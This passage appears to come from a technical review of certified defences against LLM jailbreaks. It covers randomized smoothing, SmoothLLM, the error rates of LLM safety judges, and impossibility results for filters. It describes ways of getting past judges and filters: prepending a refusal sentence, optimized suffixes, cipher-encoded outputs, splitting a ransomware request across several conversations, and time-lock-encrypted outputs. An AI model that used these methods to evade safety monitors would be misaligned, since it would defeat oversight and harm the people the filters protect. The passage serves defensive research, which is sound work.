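The first seven rows come from Eiras and colleagues, and the last two come from Gao. The false-alarm rates in Gao's rows are calculated from the reported precision and recall. Gao did not tune the instructions given to the chat models, so better wording might reduce their misses.

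The claim by Seferis and colleagues holds for the first three judges in the table. These judges flag harmless answers more often than they pass harmful ones, so the counted majority of harmless answers is smaller than the real one. But the judges' error rates are uncertain. WildGuard missed one harmful answer out of 50, which is consistent with a miss rate of up to 17% at the 99.9% confidence used for the radius. The error rates also change with the style of the answer. Rewriting the answers as stories tripled the HarmBench classifier's misses, although human readers gave the rewritten answers the same labels.

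Judges do worse against deliberate manipulation. Gao put one sentence of refusal ("I'm sorry, but I cannot help with that request") in front of otherwise unchanged harmful answers, which reversed between 39% and 88% of the correct "harmful" verdicts from chat models acting as judges. The HarmBench classifier almost always kept its verdict, but an attack that used its weights to optimize a 20-token suffix reversed 21 of 30 verdicts. Two people checked 80 of the reversed cases and concluded that all the answers were still harmful, though the refusal sentence at first misled one of them in two cases.

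Gao edited finished answers, whereas an image attacker would have to get the model to write the misleading sentence itself, which Eiras and colleagues think is feasible for at least some models. Such an attack could not change the majority verdict within the certified radius, but that guarantee is of little use if the verdict is "harmless" for answers that open with an apology and then comply.

Using several judges may not solve the problem. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that models gave under attack and that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. People considered 5,205 of them harmless, which shows that false alarms are common under attack. On a balanced subset, the four other judges they tested were on average only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. For some kinds of request, these judges agreed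 almost unanimously and were still wrong. Because the team labelled only flagged answers, the results don't measure how much harmful text judges let through overall.

### Measuring the error rate

A certificate about actual harmlessness thus needs a measured miss rate with its own margin of error. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to do this for a different kind of certificate, which states that a model's average failure rate is below a chosen limit. People and the judge both label the same small set of answers, and comparing their labels gives estimates of the judge's two error rates. The judge then labels a much larger set. Their test converts the chosen limit into the failure rate this imperfect judge should report, then makes that threshold stricter to allow for uncertainty in the estimates.

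With enough data, this keeps the chance of certifying an unsafe model close to a chosen level such as 5%. Because the error rates are uncertain, the test rejects more good models than it would if they were known exactly. With a weak judge, the test can do worse than using the human labels alone.

The guarantee also applies to an average over prompts, so correcting the vote for one image would require people to label answers to noisy copies of that image. Those labels could replace the judge's votes. If people label 100 such answers and find all of them harmless, the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.75.

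Measuring a judge's errors once and reusing the result would save work. Lee and colleagues show that this is valid if the errors depend only on the true label. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where they also depend on which model wrote the answer. The task was to mark answers to biology questions as correct or incorrect. For one judge, the quantity 1 − a − b was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. Since the correction divides by this quantity, a value of 0.09 magnifies any error in the numerator about elevenfold. In one comparison, a shared correction ranked the worse model first with high confidence. Spotting harm is a different task, but a judge calibrated on one chatbot could fail on another in the same way.

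*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) argues that no single answer to whether a text is safe is correct for everyone, because operators have different policies. The judges it tested mostly kept to their own boundary between safe and unsafe text, even when their instructions described a different one. A judge's miss rate therefore holds only for the policy it was measured against, and an operator with stricter rules cannot reuse it.

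### Could a better judge remove the errors?

Several theoretical results limit what any automatic judge can do. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts from Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A judge that must decide whether generated code will behave harmfully faces this problem. The paper acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but cites malware detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for idealized rules about whether an output is true or what it does when run. It adds that a guard that is itself a language model has the same limit, and that none of this shows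 guardrails to be ineffective.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any language model M, one can construct a second model M′ whose outputs no filter with limited computing time can distinguish from those of M. Yet the outputs of M′ are harmful under a suitably defined measure of harm. A model picks its tokens using random numbers, and M′ replaces these with an encrypted message that looks just as random. The decryption key is the solution to a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a very long time and that extra processors cannot speed up. A filter must solve the puzzle to recover the message, so even one that runs for longer than the model fails if it lacks the time to finish that calculation.

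This is the worst case for the error correction. The filter passes harmful and harmless outputs at practically the same rate, so 1 − a − b is close to zero and the votes carry almost no information about harm. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, and M′ is an artificial model built to defeat filters, so the theorem gives no reason to think that Gemma 2 fails on LLaVA's answers. But it does rule out a general proof that some efficient judge has a low error rate on every model, so the error rate has to be measured on the model in use.

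Secret codes are a more practical problem. Glukhov and colleagues consider a user who asks the model to encode its answer, for instance by shifting each letter three places. The encoded text is as harmful as the original to anyone who can decode it. If the user might know any possible code, every output could be an encoding of something forbidden, and a judge that sees only the output must forbid everything or permit everything. The argument assumes the model can carry out any encoding it is told to use. Language models make mistakes at this, but Glukhov and colleagues note that a model with a code interpreter could do it reliably. In the setup of Seferis and colleagues, the encoding request would be part of the fixed text prompt. Every noisy copy of the image could produce an encoded answer that the judge labels harmless, and the system would then certify a large radius.

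Even a judge that never mislabels an answer can miss some harm. Glukhov and colleagues describe how a user could build ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment for unlocking them, by requesting its components in separate conversations and then combining them. Each component is an ordinary function with legitimate uses, so the judge would be right to call each answer harmless, and each certificate would be correct.

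## How many words can change before the guarantee runs out?

The certificates for LLaVA cover changes to the image but assume the text prompt stays fixed. Most jailbreaks are text, and Gaussian noise can't be added directly to words because they are discrete. Smoothing for text therefore needs noise that changes whole tokens.

Chen and colleagues analyse two kinds of random noise. Masking blanks out each token independently with probability β. Random replacement, instead of leaving a blank, substitutes a different token chosen uniformly from the rest of the vocabulary. In both cases the attacker may replace up to d tokens of the prompt, so the certified radius is measured in tokens.

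The base model in their experiments is a detector, a language model that answers only "safe" or "unsafe". A second model first tries to restore the damaged text in a noisy copy of the prompt, as Carlini and colleagues clean up noisy photographs before classifying them. The detector then reads the result. The restoration step needs no separate proof because the proof applies to the restorer and detector together as one unknown function.

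### A knapsack of noisy prompts

The detector flags a noisy copy of a harmful prompt with probability p. After the attacker changes d tokens, this probability becomes p′. The certificate requires a lower bound on p′. As with images, the method assumes nothing about the detector except p, so it looks for the lowest p′ that any detector with the same p could have.

Because only finitely many noisy texts exist, the search for the worst detector is a knapsack problem, in which items of different weight and value are packed into a bag. Each possible noisy text is an item. Its weight is the probability that the noise produces it from the original prompt, and its value is the probability that the noise produces it from the attacked prompt. Packing an item means that the detector flags that text. The total weight must equal p, and the total value is p′. The usual knapsack problem maximizes the total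 value, but the worst detector is the one that minimizes it.

The problem has a simple solution, which is to pack the texts in order of their ratio of value to weight, lowest first, until the bag is full. If the last text does not fit, we pack a fraction of it, which means that the detector flags that text only some of the time. Texts cannot be split if the detector always gives the same answer to the same text. Chen and colleagues solve that version with a slower algorithm, which can give a better bound.

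One calculation covers every attack that changes d tokens, because all such attacks lead to the same list of weights and values.

Like the radius for images, the bound is tight, meaning that nobody can improve it knowing only p. A detector could flag exactly the texts in the packed bag, in which case it would have the observed p and its p′ would equal the bound. With Gaussian noise, the same procedure gives the formula of Cohen and colleagues. A better bound would have to use another fact about the detector, and Chen and colleagues suggest using a limit on how fast its output can change.

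### What one changed word costs

Masking makes the packing very easy, because there are only two kinds of noisy text.

In some copies, the blanks cover all d changed tokens. Such a copy looks the same whichever prompt it came from, so its value equals its weight. Each changed token is blanked with probability β, so these copies have a total probability of β^d.

In all other copies at least one changed token is visible. If the original token is visible, the copy cannot have come from the attacked prompt, and its value is zero. These copies have a total weight of 1 − β^d, and the worst detector packs them first because they add nothing to p′. Only what remains of p has to come from the shared copies. Therefore

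p′ ≥ p − (1 − β^d),

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. Since p cannot exceed 1, the guaranteed probability cannot exceed β^d.

Suppose β is 0.1, the detector flags 90% of the noisy copies, and the attacker changes one word. The original word is visible in 90% of the copies, and these might be exactly the ones the detector flags. After the change it might flag none, so the guarantee is zero. A detector that flags 99% of the copies before the change is guaranteed to flag 9% after it, and a perfect detector is guaranteed to flag 10%. After three changes, even the perfect detector is guaranteed to flag only 0.1%.

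An image classifier does far better, even when fewer noisy copies agree. If 60% of them get the top label and σ is 0.5, the certified radius is 0.13. The distributions of noisy copies around two images that far apart overlap by about 90%, compared with 10% for two prompts that differ in one word at β = 0.1. Chen and colleagues note that noise with σ = 1 moves an ImageNet photograph by about 388 units, which is 776 times the length of a typical attack. A text attacker can't make such small changes, because the smallest possible change is a whole token.

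Random replacement is only slightly better than masking. Chen and colleagues prove that, for the same p, β and decision threshold, its certified radius is never smaller than that of masking, and that the two become equal as the vocabulary grows. Replacement can do better because the noise can turn the original word into the attacker's word. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and β = 0.1, that happens to a given word once in 500,000 copies.

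More masking increases the overlap. More than half of the copies stay untouched only if β is above 0.5 for one changed word and above 0.79 for three. At β = 0.79, the detector receives an average of two words from a ten-word request.

### Why the certificate covers a detector

In principle, the same bound applies to a chatbot and a judge, with p as the probability that the judge calls the chatbot's answer harmless. With β at most 0.25 and two changed tokens, the guaranteed probability is at most 6%. Chen and colleagues also consider proving that the answer does not begin with "sure", the opening that many attack programs aim for. For a vocabulary of 50,000, that would require a guaranteed probability of 1 − 1/50,000, which is far higher than masking can provide. Even with such a proof, an attacker could aim for a different opening.

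With a detector, the operator can choose the threshold. The system can block a prompt when only a tiny share of its noisy copies looks harmful, rather than a majority, as long as harmless prompts almost never produce a copy that looks harmful. Chen and colleagues instruct their detector to answer "safe" whenever the text is unclear, then test it on noisy copies of ordinary requests. If the detector raises no false alarm in 100,000 copies, the true false-alarm rate is below 0.000046 with 99% confidence, and they use this number as the threshold τ.

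The certificate now requires only that p − (1 − β^d) is at least τ. Solving for d gives the certified radius for masking:

d = log(1 − p + τ) / log β, rounded down.

The quantity 1 − p is the share of noisy copies in which the detector misses the harmful request. For β = 0.1 and τ = 0.000046, the formula allows these misses:

| Certified radius in tokens | Most misses allowed per million noisy copies |
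| --- | --- |
| 1 | 99,954 |
| 2 | 9,954 |
| 3 | 954 |
| 4 | 54 |
| 5 | impossible |

Even a perfect detector cannot achieve a radius of 5, because 0.1⁵ is smaller than the threshold. Distinguishing a rate of 54 misses in a million from 100 in a million requires a great many copies. Chen and colleagues use a million for each request, ten times as many as Cohen and colleagues used for each photograph.

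Under the certified rule, users would also need many samples, not just the developers who certify the system. At the edge of the radius, the certificate guarantees only that the detector flags about one copy in 22,000. At that rate, a system that checked one copy of the attacked prompt would almost always let it through, and it would have to check about 100,000 copies to have a 99% chance of seeing at least one flagged. Chen and colleagues argue that developers need the many samples only once, for certification, and that users need a single run. They do concede, in discussing limitations, that the low threshold requires many samples and restricts practical use.

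### The measured radii

Chen and colleagues certified detectors on AdvBench, a collection of short harmful requests. These are the average radii when the attacker can replace tokens anywhere in the request and β is 0.1:

| Language model used as the detector | Masking, in tokens | Random replacement, in tokens | Random replacement of characters, in characters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 | 2.25 |
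| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 | 3.24 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 | 3.16 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 | 3.84 |

The last column uses the same kind of noise as SmoothLLM, and its figures look larger only because they count characters. The certificate is separate from SmoothLLM's own guarantee, which depends on an assumption about attacks.

Suffix attacks are easier to certify against because the attacker doesn't change the request. The team pads the request with 50 arbitrary tokens and adds no noise to the first part of the prompt. That part stays intact in every copy, so the detector can still work with more of the rest masked or replaced. With Llama-3-8B as the detector and β = 0.25, the average certified suffix length is 6.57 tokens for masking and 6.41 for random replacement. At β = 0.5, the averages are 12.35 and 11.47.

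The paper's abstract attributes the 6.41 figure to GPT-4o, but both tables that contain the number list it under Llama-3-8B. GPT-4o's result is the 2.02 for changes anywhere in the request.

The paper also states a threshold for β = 0.25 that is inconsistent with its reported radii. With the stated threshold of 0.00046, the masking formula cannot give a radius above 5, so the reported average of 6.57 is impossible. A threshold of 0.000046 would allow radii up to 7 and fits the reported figures, so the stated value is probably a misprint. If 0.00046 is correct, the reported suffix radii are too large.

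A suffix certificate of length six has to cover every shorter suffix too. Chen and colleagues give the example of a defence that always deletes the last two tokens of a prompt. It removes any two-token suffix, but if the attacker adds only one token, the defence also deletes the last token of the request.

Six tokens is well short of the 20 that attack programs commonly use. More masking would close the gap, and at β = 1 the suffix disappears and the radius becomes infinite. This is essentially what Kumar and colleagues do when they delete the end of the prompt and check the rest. Chen and colleagues consider an infinite radius undesirable because they think a suffix such as "Do not answer this" makes a harmful request harmless.

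### The ceiling set by meaning

The same problem limits certificates against word replacement, and Chen and colleagues call this limit the Human Bound. If K is the smallest number of token replacements that makes a harmful request harmless (1 when replacing "bomb" with "cake" is enough), a correct detector's certified radius is at most K − 1. This limit averages 2.12 tokens on AdvBench.

Compared with that, GPT-4o's 2.02 is close to the best possible result. The low figure reflects the requests as much as the method, because the requests are so short that three well-chosen replacements usually turn them into different requests.

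K also limits p. The noise hides all K deciding words with probability β^K. The remaining text could then just as well have come from a harmless request, so a detector that raises no false alarms has to let it pass. Therefore p is at most 1 − β^K. For K = 3 and β = 0.1, the detector must miss at least 1,000 copies in a million. That is slightly too many for a radius of 3, so the formula gives a radius of 2, which is the ceiling. The low threshold lets a very good detector reach the ceiling on short requests.

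If the detector misses every copy in which the K words are hidden, a majority vote can certify one changed word only if β − β^K exceeds one half. No masking rate β satisfies this when K is 4 or less. K averages about 3 on AdvBench, so a majority vote could not certify even one changed word for a typical request.

The ceiling depends on which texts count as possible requests. When Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o instead of a diffusion model to fill in the blanks, the average radius for masking rose to 2.76, above the supposed ceiling of 2.12. They attribute this to the ceiling also counting ungrammatical harmless sentences, such as "How don't make an explosive bomb", which GPT-4o does not produce when it restores a text. With the larger radius, the detector must wrongly flag such a sentence if a user writes it.

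Longer prompts could in principle tolerate more changes. To test this, Chen and colleagues repeated each request several times within one prompt, so that an attacker would have to alter every repetition. They used Llama-3-8B with masking:

| Times the request appears | Ceiling set by meaning | Average radius, β = 0.1 | Average radius, β = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.12 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
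| 2 | 5.24 | 3.70 | 4.20 |
| 3 | 8.36 | 3.94 | 5.90 |
| 5 | 14.6 | 3.88 | 6.84 |

The certificates level off while the ceiling keeps rising, at a point that follows from the formula. A threshold of 0.000046 limits the radius to 4 at β = 0.1 and to 7 at β = 0.25, however good the detector is. For five repetitions, the best value that any of the paper's settings could reach is 7.96, a little over half the ceiling.

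Lengthening a prompt by repeating it also gives an optimistic result, because repetition multiplies the words that matter. A jailbreak that wraps one harmful request in 300 words of fiction may still have a K of 1 or 2, in which case its ceiling is as low as that of the bare request.

### Showing the model fewer words

Instead of masking each word with a fixed probability, a system can keep a fixed number of randomly chosen words and hide the rest. If a prompt has N words, the attacker changes r of them and the system keeps k, the share of copies with no changed word in them is

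ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For a 20-word prompt with 3 changed words, keeping 2 words leaves (17/20) × (16/19), or 72%, of the copies untouched. Keeping 10 leaves about 11%.

By the same argument as for masking, the attack lowers the probability of the top label by at most 1 − ρ. To keep a majority, the label must start with more than 1.5 − ρ of the votes. The table works this out for the 20-word prompt with 3 changed words:

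| Words kept | Copies without a changed word | Share of votes needed before the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 85% | 65% |
| 2 | 72% | 78% |
| 3 | 60% | 90% |
| 4 | 49% | impossible |
| 10 | 11% | impossible |

The model would have to correctly recognize the request nine times out of ten from three random words out of twenty. To protect against a single changed word, the system could keep up to nine words. If it keeps half of the words or more, a majority vote cannot certify robustness to any change.

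In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) use this kind of noise in a method they call Certified Semantic Smoothing. They fine-tune Llama-3-8B on prompts with missing words so that it learns to judge incomplete text. The guarantee covers the label, "refusal" or "compliance", that wins a majority vote over the noisy copies, but not the wording of the answer.

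They also divide the prompt into two parts. The first part is the operator's instructions and the chat template, which is the fixed text that software puts around each message. This part stays visible in every copy, and the proof assumes that the attacker cannot alter it, which is reasonable when the operator's own software adds it. The second part is the user's message. The attacker can change only this part, so N counts only the words in the message.

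Cheng and colleagues describe an attacker who may replace, insert or delete tokens, but their certificate covers only replacements. The proof compares the original and altered messages position by position, and inserting one word at the start shifts every later word.

If the system keeps 70% of the words, a single changed word appears in 70% of the copies, so a majority vote cannot certify even one change. Yet for that setting, one table gives an average radius of about 14.6 tokens and another gives a median of 8.

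The proof requires the top label's lead over the other label to exceed 2(1 − ρ), but the theorem as printed requires only a lead above 1 − 2ρ. With two labels, the printed condition is equivalent to p > 1 − ρ. This guarantees only that some noisy copies of the attacked prompt still produce a refusal, but the defence needs most of them to, because it decides by majority.

The difference is large at every setting. The last column below shows the largest radius the proof supports for a long message, even if all 100,000 noisy copies agree. The exam column shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

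| Share of words kept | Exam score | Reported median radius | Largest radius the proof supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 34.2% | 28 | 6 |
| 30% | 56.1% | 21 | 1 |
| 50% | 65.8% | 15 | 0 |
| 70% | 67.9% | 8 | 0 |
| 90% | 68.3% | 1 | 0 |

With 70% of the words kept and 100,000 samples, even the printed condition cannot give a radius above 7, so it is unclear how Cheng and colleagues arrived at the 14.6 they report.

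The attack tests do not depend on the theorem. The defence reduced a suffix-search program's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2% when it kept 70% of the words. It may well be useful, but this result covers only one attack program, and noise is known to make such searches fail even when a successful suffix exists.

### Repairing the noisy copies

Making the noisy copies easier to classify can also raise the radius. In self-denoising, a method from 2024, the language model fills in the masked words itself and then classifies the repaired text. The proof for masking still applies if the repair uses only the unmasked words, because two prompts that differ only in masked words then produce the same repaired text.

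*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) aims to improve on this and to avoid the computation needed for a large model to repair every copy. The system first uses a language model to pick out the most important words and drops the others. It makes noisy copies of the shortened text by replacing words with synonyms from a dictionary database. It then groups the copies by meaning, keeps only the largest group, and takes the vote within it. The attacker may replace words, and the certificate covers a short label, which is the sentiment of a sentence, the topic of a news item or the final number in a mathematics problem.

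With ChatGPT-3.5 as the base model, they report these average radii in words:

| Task | Masking alone | Self-denoising | CluCERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| News topics (AG News) | 2.78 | 3.08 | 3.51 |
| Mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.16 |

Wang and colleagues shortened the input for every method, so the radii in all three columns are measured in changed words of the shortened text. But an attacker changes the original text. A radius of 1 would apply to the original only if changing one word there never changed more than one word of the shortened version.

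They do not prove this, and there is no obvious reason for it to hold. The filter is a language model that ranks words by importance, so replacing a single word can alter the ranking and make the filter keep a different set of words. The shortened texts can then differ in several places. An attacker might even find a replacement that makes the filter drop the word "not". The certificate covers only the stability of the label after filtering, so it does not protect against attacks on the filter.

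The synonyms create another problem. The proof assumes that a hidden word leaves no trace in the noisy copy, but the program chooses each synonym based on the word it replaces. If the attacker has replaced "thoughtful" with "polite", the copy may contain a synonym of "polite" at the position that the proof treats as hidden. The two prompts then no longer produce identical copies, so the overlap that the proof relies on is gone.

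The grouping step has a similar gap. Wang and colleagues show that their formula gives a larger radius if discarding the smaller groups raises the top label's share of votes. But they derived the formula for votes over all copies, and the theorem does not cover the possibility that the largest group for the attacked text may contain quite different copies.

Finally, the formula contains a factor for how often a visible change alters the label. The proof defines it as a worst case over all texts and attacks. In practice the team sets it equal to the observed vote share, assuming that the label is roughly independent of whether a changed word is visible. This is a poor assumption for an attack, because an attacker chooses words that affect the label. The assumption changes the numbers only slightly. If 90% of the votes agree, it lowers the share of copies that must be untouched for a majority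 certificate from 60% to 56%. But the certificate still depends on the assumption, even apart from the other gaps.

*CluCERT* mentions jailbreak defence in its abstract, but its experiments cover only the three tasks in the table and two programs that attack text classifiers.

### Inserted and deleted words

Real attackers add and remove words as well as replacing them. The natural measure is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) certifies text classifiers against all three kinds of edit, although its noise only deletes words.

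Deletion is enough because it can reduce two texts of different lengths to the same shorter text. Suppose the noise removes each word with probability ψ and the top label has probability p. Consider an attacker who makes r edits of one kind:

- If the attacker inserts r words, the noise removes all of them with probability ψ^r. What is left is an ordinary noisy copy of the original, so the label keeps a probability of at least pψ^r.
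- If the attacker deletes r words, the noisy copies of the attacked text are the same as those copies of the original that happen to lack these r words. In the worst case all the wrong labels fall among them, so the label keeps at least 1 − (1 − p)/ψ^r.
- If the attacker replaces r words, the result is the same as for masking, p − (1 − ψ^r).

With p = 0.95 and ψ = 0.9, a majority survives 6 insertions, 21 deletions or 5 replacements. The attacker can choose the type of edit, so the certified edit distance is 5, the smallest of the three.

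Such a high deletion rate suits only long texts, because it leaves about 50 words of a 500-word email but only one word of a ten-word sentence. Earlier deletion methods used a single rate for all inputs. AdaptDel increases the rate with the length of the text, so that roughly the same number of words remains. If that number is 40, a 200-word text loses 80% of its words and a 1,000-word text loses 96%.

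This complicates the proof, because an attacker who inserts a word also changes the deletion rate. Huang and colleagues handle this with another knapsack calculation. The result depends only on p, the lengths of the two texts, and the length of the longest text that can be made from both by deleting words. Their program can therefore check every combination of insertions, deletions and replacements for a given number of edits without listing the attacked texts.

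In tests on restaurant and film reviews, spam emails and unreliable news, the method raised the average certified radius by more than 50% over earlier methods and lowered accuracy on unaltered texts by at most two percentage points. The tests used RoBERTa, a language model small enough to run thousands of times per text.

The paper's headline improvement of "up to 30 orders of magnitude" refers to the number of different texts that the certificate covers. For a 300-word text and a vocabulary of 50,000, going from five replaced words to six multiplies that number by about 2.5 million, so 30 orders of magnitude correspond to only about five more replaced words.

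Huang and colleagues would like to limit changes that keep a text's meaning, and they describe edit distance as a stand-in for this. They also observe that longer texts tolerate more deletion. That is plausible for a film review, where many sentences express the same opinion and forty random words usually reveal it. But a request for dangerous instructions may depend on a single word in a long message. Deleting 96% of the words removes that word from 24 copies in 25, so a majority vote would label the message harmless even without an attack.

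## What do the guarantees of jailbreak defences assume about the attack?

Certificates that allow for every possible replacement word cover only a few changed tokens, but attack programs commonly append 20. A guarantee can cover longer attacks if it assumes something about how they work. SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues introduced in October 2023, assumes that a jailbreak stops working when a few of its characters change.

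The assumption came from experiments with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a program that searches for jailbreak suffixes, which are usually gibberish. Its suffixes made two open chat models, Vicuna and Llama 2, give forbidden answers to 98% and 51% of requests. Robey and colleagues then randomly changed characters in the finished suffixes. Changing 5% of the characters at least halved the success rate in nearly every test, and changing 10% brought it below 1% for some kinds of change.

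### A vote among damaged copies

The operator does not know whether a prompt contains a suffix or where it begins, so SmoothLLM can change characters anywhere in the prompt. It makes N copies and, in each, changes a fraction q of the characters at random, by inserting new ones, replacing scattered ones or overwriting one continuous stretch. A judge then labels the model's answers to the copies, and SmoothLLM returns an answer with the majority label.

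Robey and colleagues call a suffix k-unstable if the jailbreak fails whenever at least k of its characters have changed and works whenever fewer have. Write s for the probability that a single damaged copy defeats the attack. The defence succeeds if at least half of the copies do so, since a tie counts as a success. The probability of this is

Σ C(N, t) sᵗ (1 − s)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to t = N.

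If each copy succeeds with probability s = 0.8, a vote of 10 copies succeeds 99% of the time. With s = 0.4, it succeeds only 37% of the time. Adding copies makes the vote more likely to match the more likely outcome for a single copy, so at s = 0.4 the success rate falls to 24% with 20 copies and 3% with 100.

The value of s follows from k. Suppose the prompt has m characters, the last L of them form the suffix, and the program replaces M characters in each copy. The probability that exactly i of the replaced characters lie in the suffix is

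C(L, i) C(m − L, M − i) / C(m, M).

Each replacement is a random character from an alphabet of v characters, so it happens to match the old one with probability 1/v. To get s, one adds up the cases with i ≥ k, each multiplied by the probability that at least k of the i characters really change. (The paper prints C(M, i) where the first factor should be C(L, i). With the lengths used below, the printed version would make s smaller than 0.00002 for every k.)

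For the GCG attacks on Llama 2, the average prompt had 168 characters, of which about 96 belonged to the suffix. If the program replaces 10% of the characters, or 16 of them, from an alphabet of 100, the corrected formula gives these values:

| Changes needed to break the attack (k) | One copy defeats the attack | A vote of 10 copies succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 99% | more than 99.9% |
| 8 | 79% | 99% |
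| 9 | 62% | 86% |
| 10 | 41% | 39% |
| 12 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 17 or more | 0% | 0% |

A defence that is almost certain to stop one attack may fail most of the time against another that still works with two more characters changed. The operator can overwrite more characters to compensate, but this also garbles ordinary questions. When 5% of the characters were overwritten in each of 20 copies of the prompt, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

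Requiring a majority helps only if the judge sometimes mistakes a harmful answer for a harmless one. With a reliable judge, the program could return any answer judged harmless, and at s = 0.4 at least one of ten copies produces a harmless answer 99.4% of the time.

Robey and colleagues tried a similar rule to reduce the damage to ordinary answers. If even one copy gets an unobjectionable answer, this variant returns the model's answer to the original, undamaged prompt. As described, this would let through the attacks that SmoothLLM is meant to stop, because a fragile suffix fails on the copies but still works on the original. Yet the paper reports that no GCG attack succeeded against Vicuna with this variant, compared with 58% without a defence, so the software probably worked differently from the description.

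### Why the certificate is conditional

In ordinary randomized smoothing, the operator measures votes on a clean input and uses them to prove a guarantee for every altered input nearby. SmoothLLM's formula instead starts from a prompt that an attacker has already altered, and calculates the result of the vote from an assumption about how the model responds to damaged versions of that prompt. Its certificate therefore holds only if the attack has the assumed property.

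This explains why ten copies can seem to protect against a 96-character suffix, even though the worst-case certificates that Chen and colleagues computed for the same kind of noise cover only two to four characters on average.

The number k depends on both the attack and the model. Nobody can determine it from a prompt alone, and measuring it requires having the attack. The formula would be useful for predicting the defence's success before an attack arrives, but k is unknown then. Once an attacked prompt arrives, the operator can run the copies and count the votes without the formula.

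An attacker with a copy of the model can also choose k, by damaging candidate suffixes at random and keeping those that still work. Robey and colleagues searched for such suffixes with a modified version of GCG. GCG needs gradients, which measure how a small change in the input affects the result, and SmoothLLM's random character changes and vote do not provide any. They therefore attacked a substitute that changes tokens instead of characters, then tried the resulting suffixes on SmoothLLM, where they were no stronger than ordinary GCG suffixes. This result covers one search method and does not rule out sturdier suffixes. Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), an attack in which a second language model keeps rewording the request, needs no gradients.

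Even for a suffix with a known k, the proof has a gap, because k-instability is defined for changes to the suffix alone, while SmoothLLM also changes the request. In the example above, about 7 of the 16 replaced characters are in the request, and the proof treats them as having no effect. They might make the request unreadable, which would usually help the defence, or they might misspell a word that would otherwise have triggered a refusal.

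The judge can also break the assumption. For GCG, Robey and colleagues counted an answer as a jailbreak if it contained none of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry". Under strong noise, Llama 2 sometimes replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and the judge counted this harmless reply as a jailbreak. The list for commercial models also included "illegal", "creativity" and "awesome coffee", so a harmful answer containing any of these phrases would count as a successful defence.

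### Estimating fragility from known attacks

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether attacks fail once enough characters change. They ran GCG and PAIR against the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, changing more and more characters in the attacks. The success rate fell quickly at first and then levelled off above zero.

They replace k-instability with a weaker condition. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if, among the damaged copies in which at least k suffix characters have changed, the jailbreak still works on at most a share ε. The condition covers damage to the whole prompt, so it also closes the gap about noise in the request. If it holds, then

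s ≥ (1 − ε) × P(at least k changes fall in the suffix).

For copies with fewer changes, the bound assumes that the attack always works. The binomial formula then converts s into a success rate for the vote. (The printed bound counts characters that the program selects for replacement, including the one in a hundred that gets its old value back, so it is slightly too high.)

This much is proved. The values of k and ε come from curves fitted to the attack results, with the form

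attack success after i changes = a e^(−bi) + c.

The exponential may arise because a suffix depends on a few critical characters. If each random change has the same chance of hitting one, the chance of missing them all shrinks by a constant factor with each change. The constant c is the success rate that remains after many changes. For GCG on Llama 2, it was 1.3% when the program replaced scattered characters and 4.3% when it overwrote a continuous stretch. PAIR generally had a higher c and a slower decline, as expected, since a few typing errors rarely hide the meaning of a fluent paragraph. If the success rate really stays above zero, no value of k satisfies the original definition, although some of the remaining successes may be judge errors.

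In a worked example, Kumarappan and Mehrotra imagine an organization that wants Llama 2 to withstand GCG at least 95% of the time, so it accepts ε = 0.05. The fitted curve drops below 5% at six changes, so k is 6. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and 10% noise, at least six changes fall in the suffix 98% of the time, which makes s at least 0.93. The paper recommends ten copies, but by its formula two would be enough, and ten would reduce the failure rate to about 1 in 50,000.

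That figure depends on how the 5% is spread across suffixes. In the formula, ε describes a single suffix, but the curve averages over many. If every suffix works on 5% of its damaged copies, a vote over ten copies almost always blocks it. If instead 5% of suffixes always survive the damage and the rest never do, the average is the same, but the vote fails for one suffix in 20 however many copies the operator uses. An attacker who finds such a suffix can keep using it. Telling these cases apart requires data on how often each suffix survives repeated damage.

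A tighter version of the bound also uses the fitted curve for copies with fewer than k changes, so more of the result depends on data from old attacks. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that their parameters apply only to the combination of model and attack they measured them on, and they assume the attacker does not adapt to the defence. An operator would have to fit new curves for every new attack, and could do so only after seeing it.

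### Repairing the copies before the vote

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, try to reduce the damage that SmoothLLM does to ordinary questions. Their program disrupts each copy of the prompt by changing random characters or words, then rectifies it with one of seven operations, such as correcting the spelling, summarizing or paraphrasing. The model answers the rectified copies, and a judge labels each answer as an acceptance or a refusal. If at least half are refusals, the user receives one of them. Otherwise, the user receives the model's answer to the original question.

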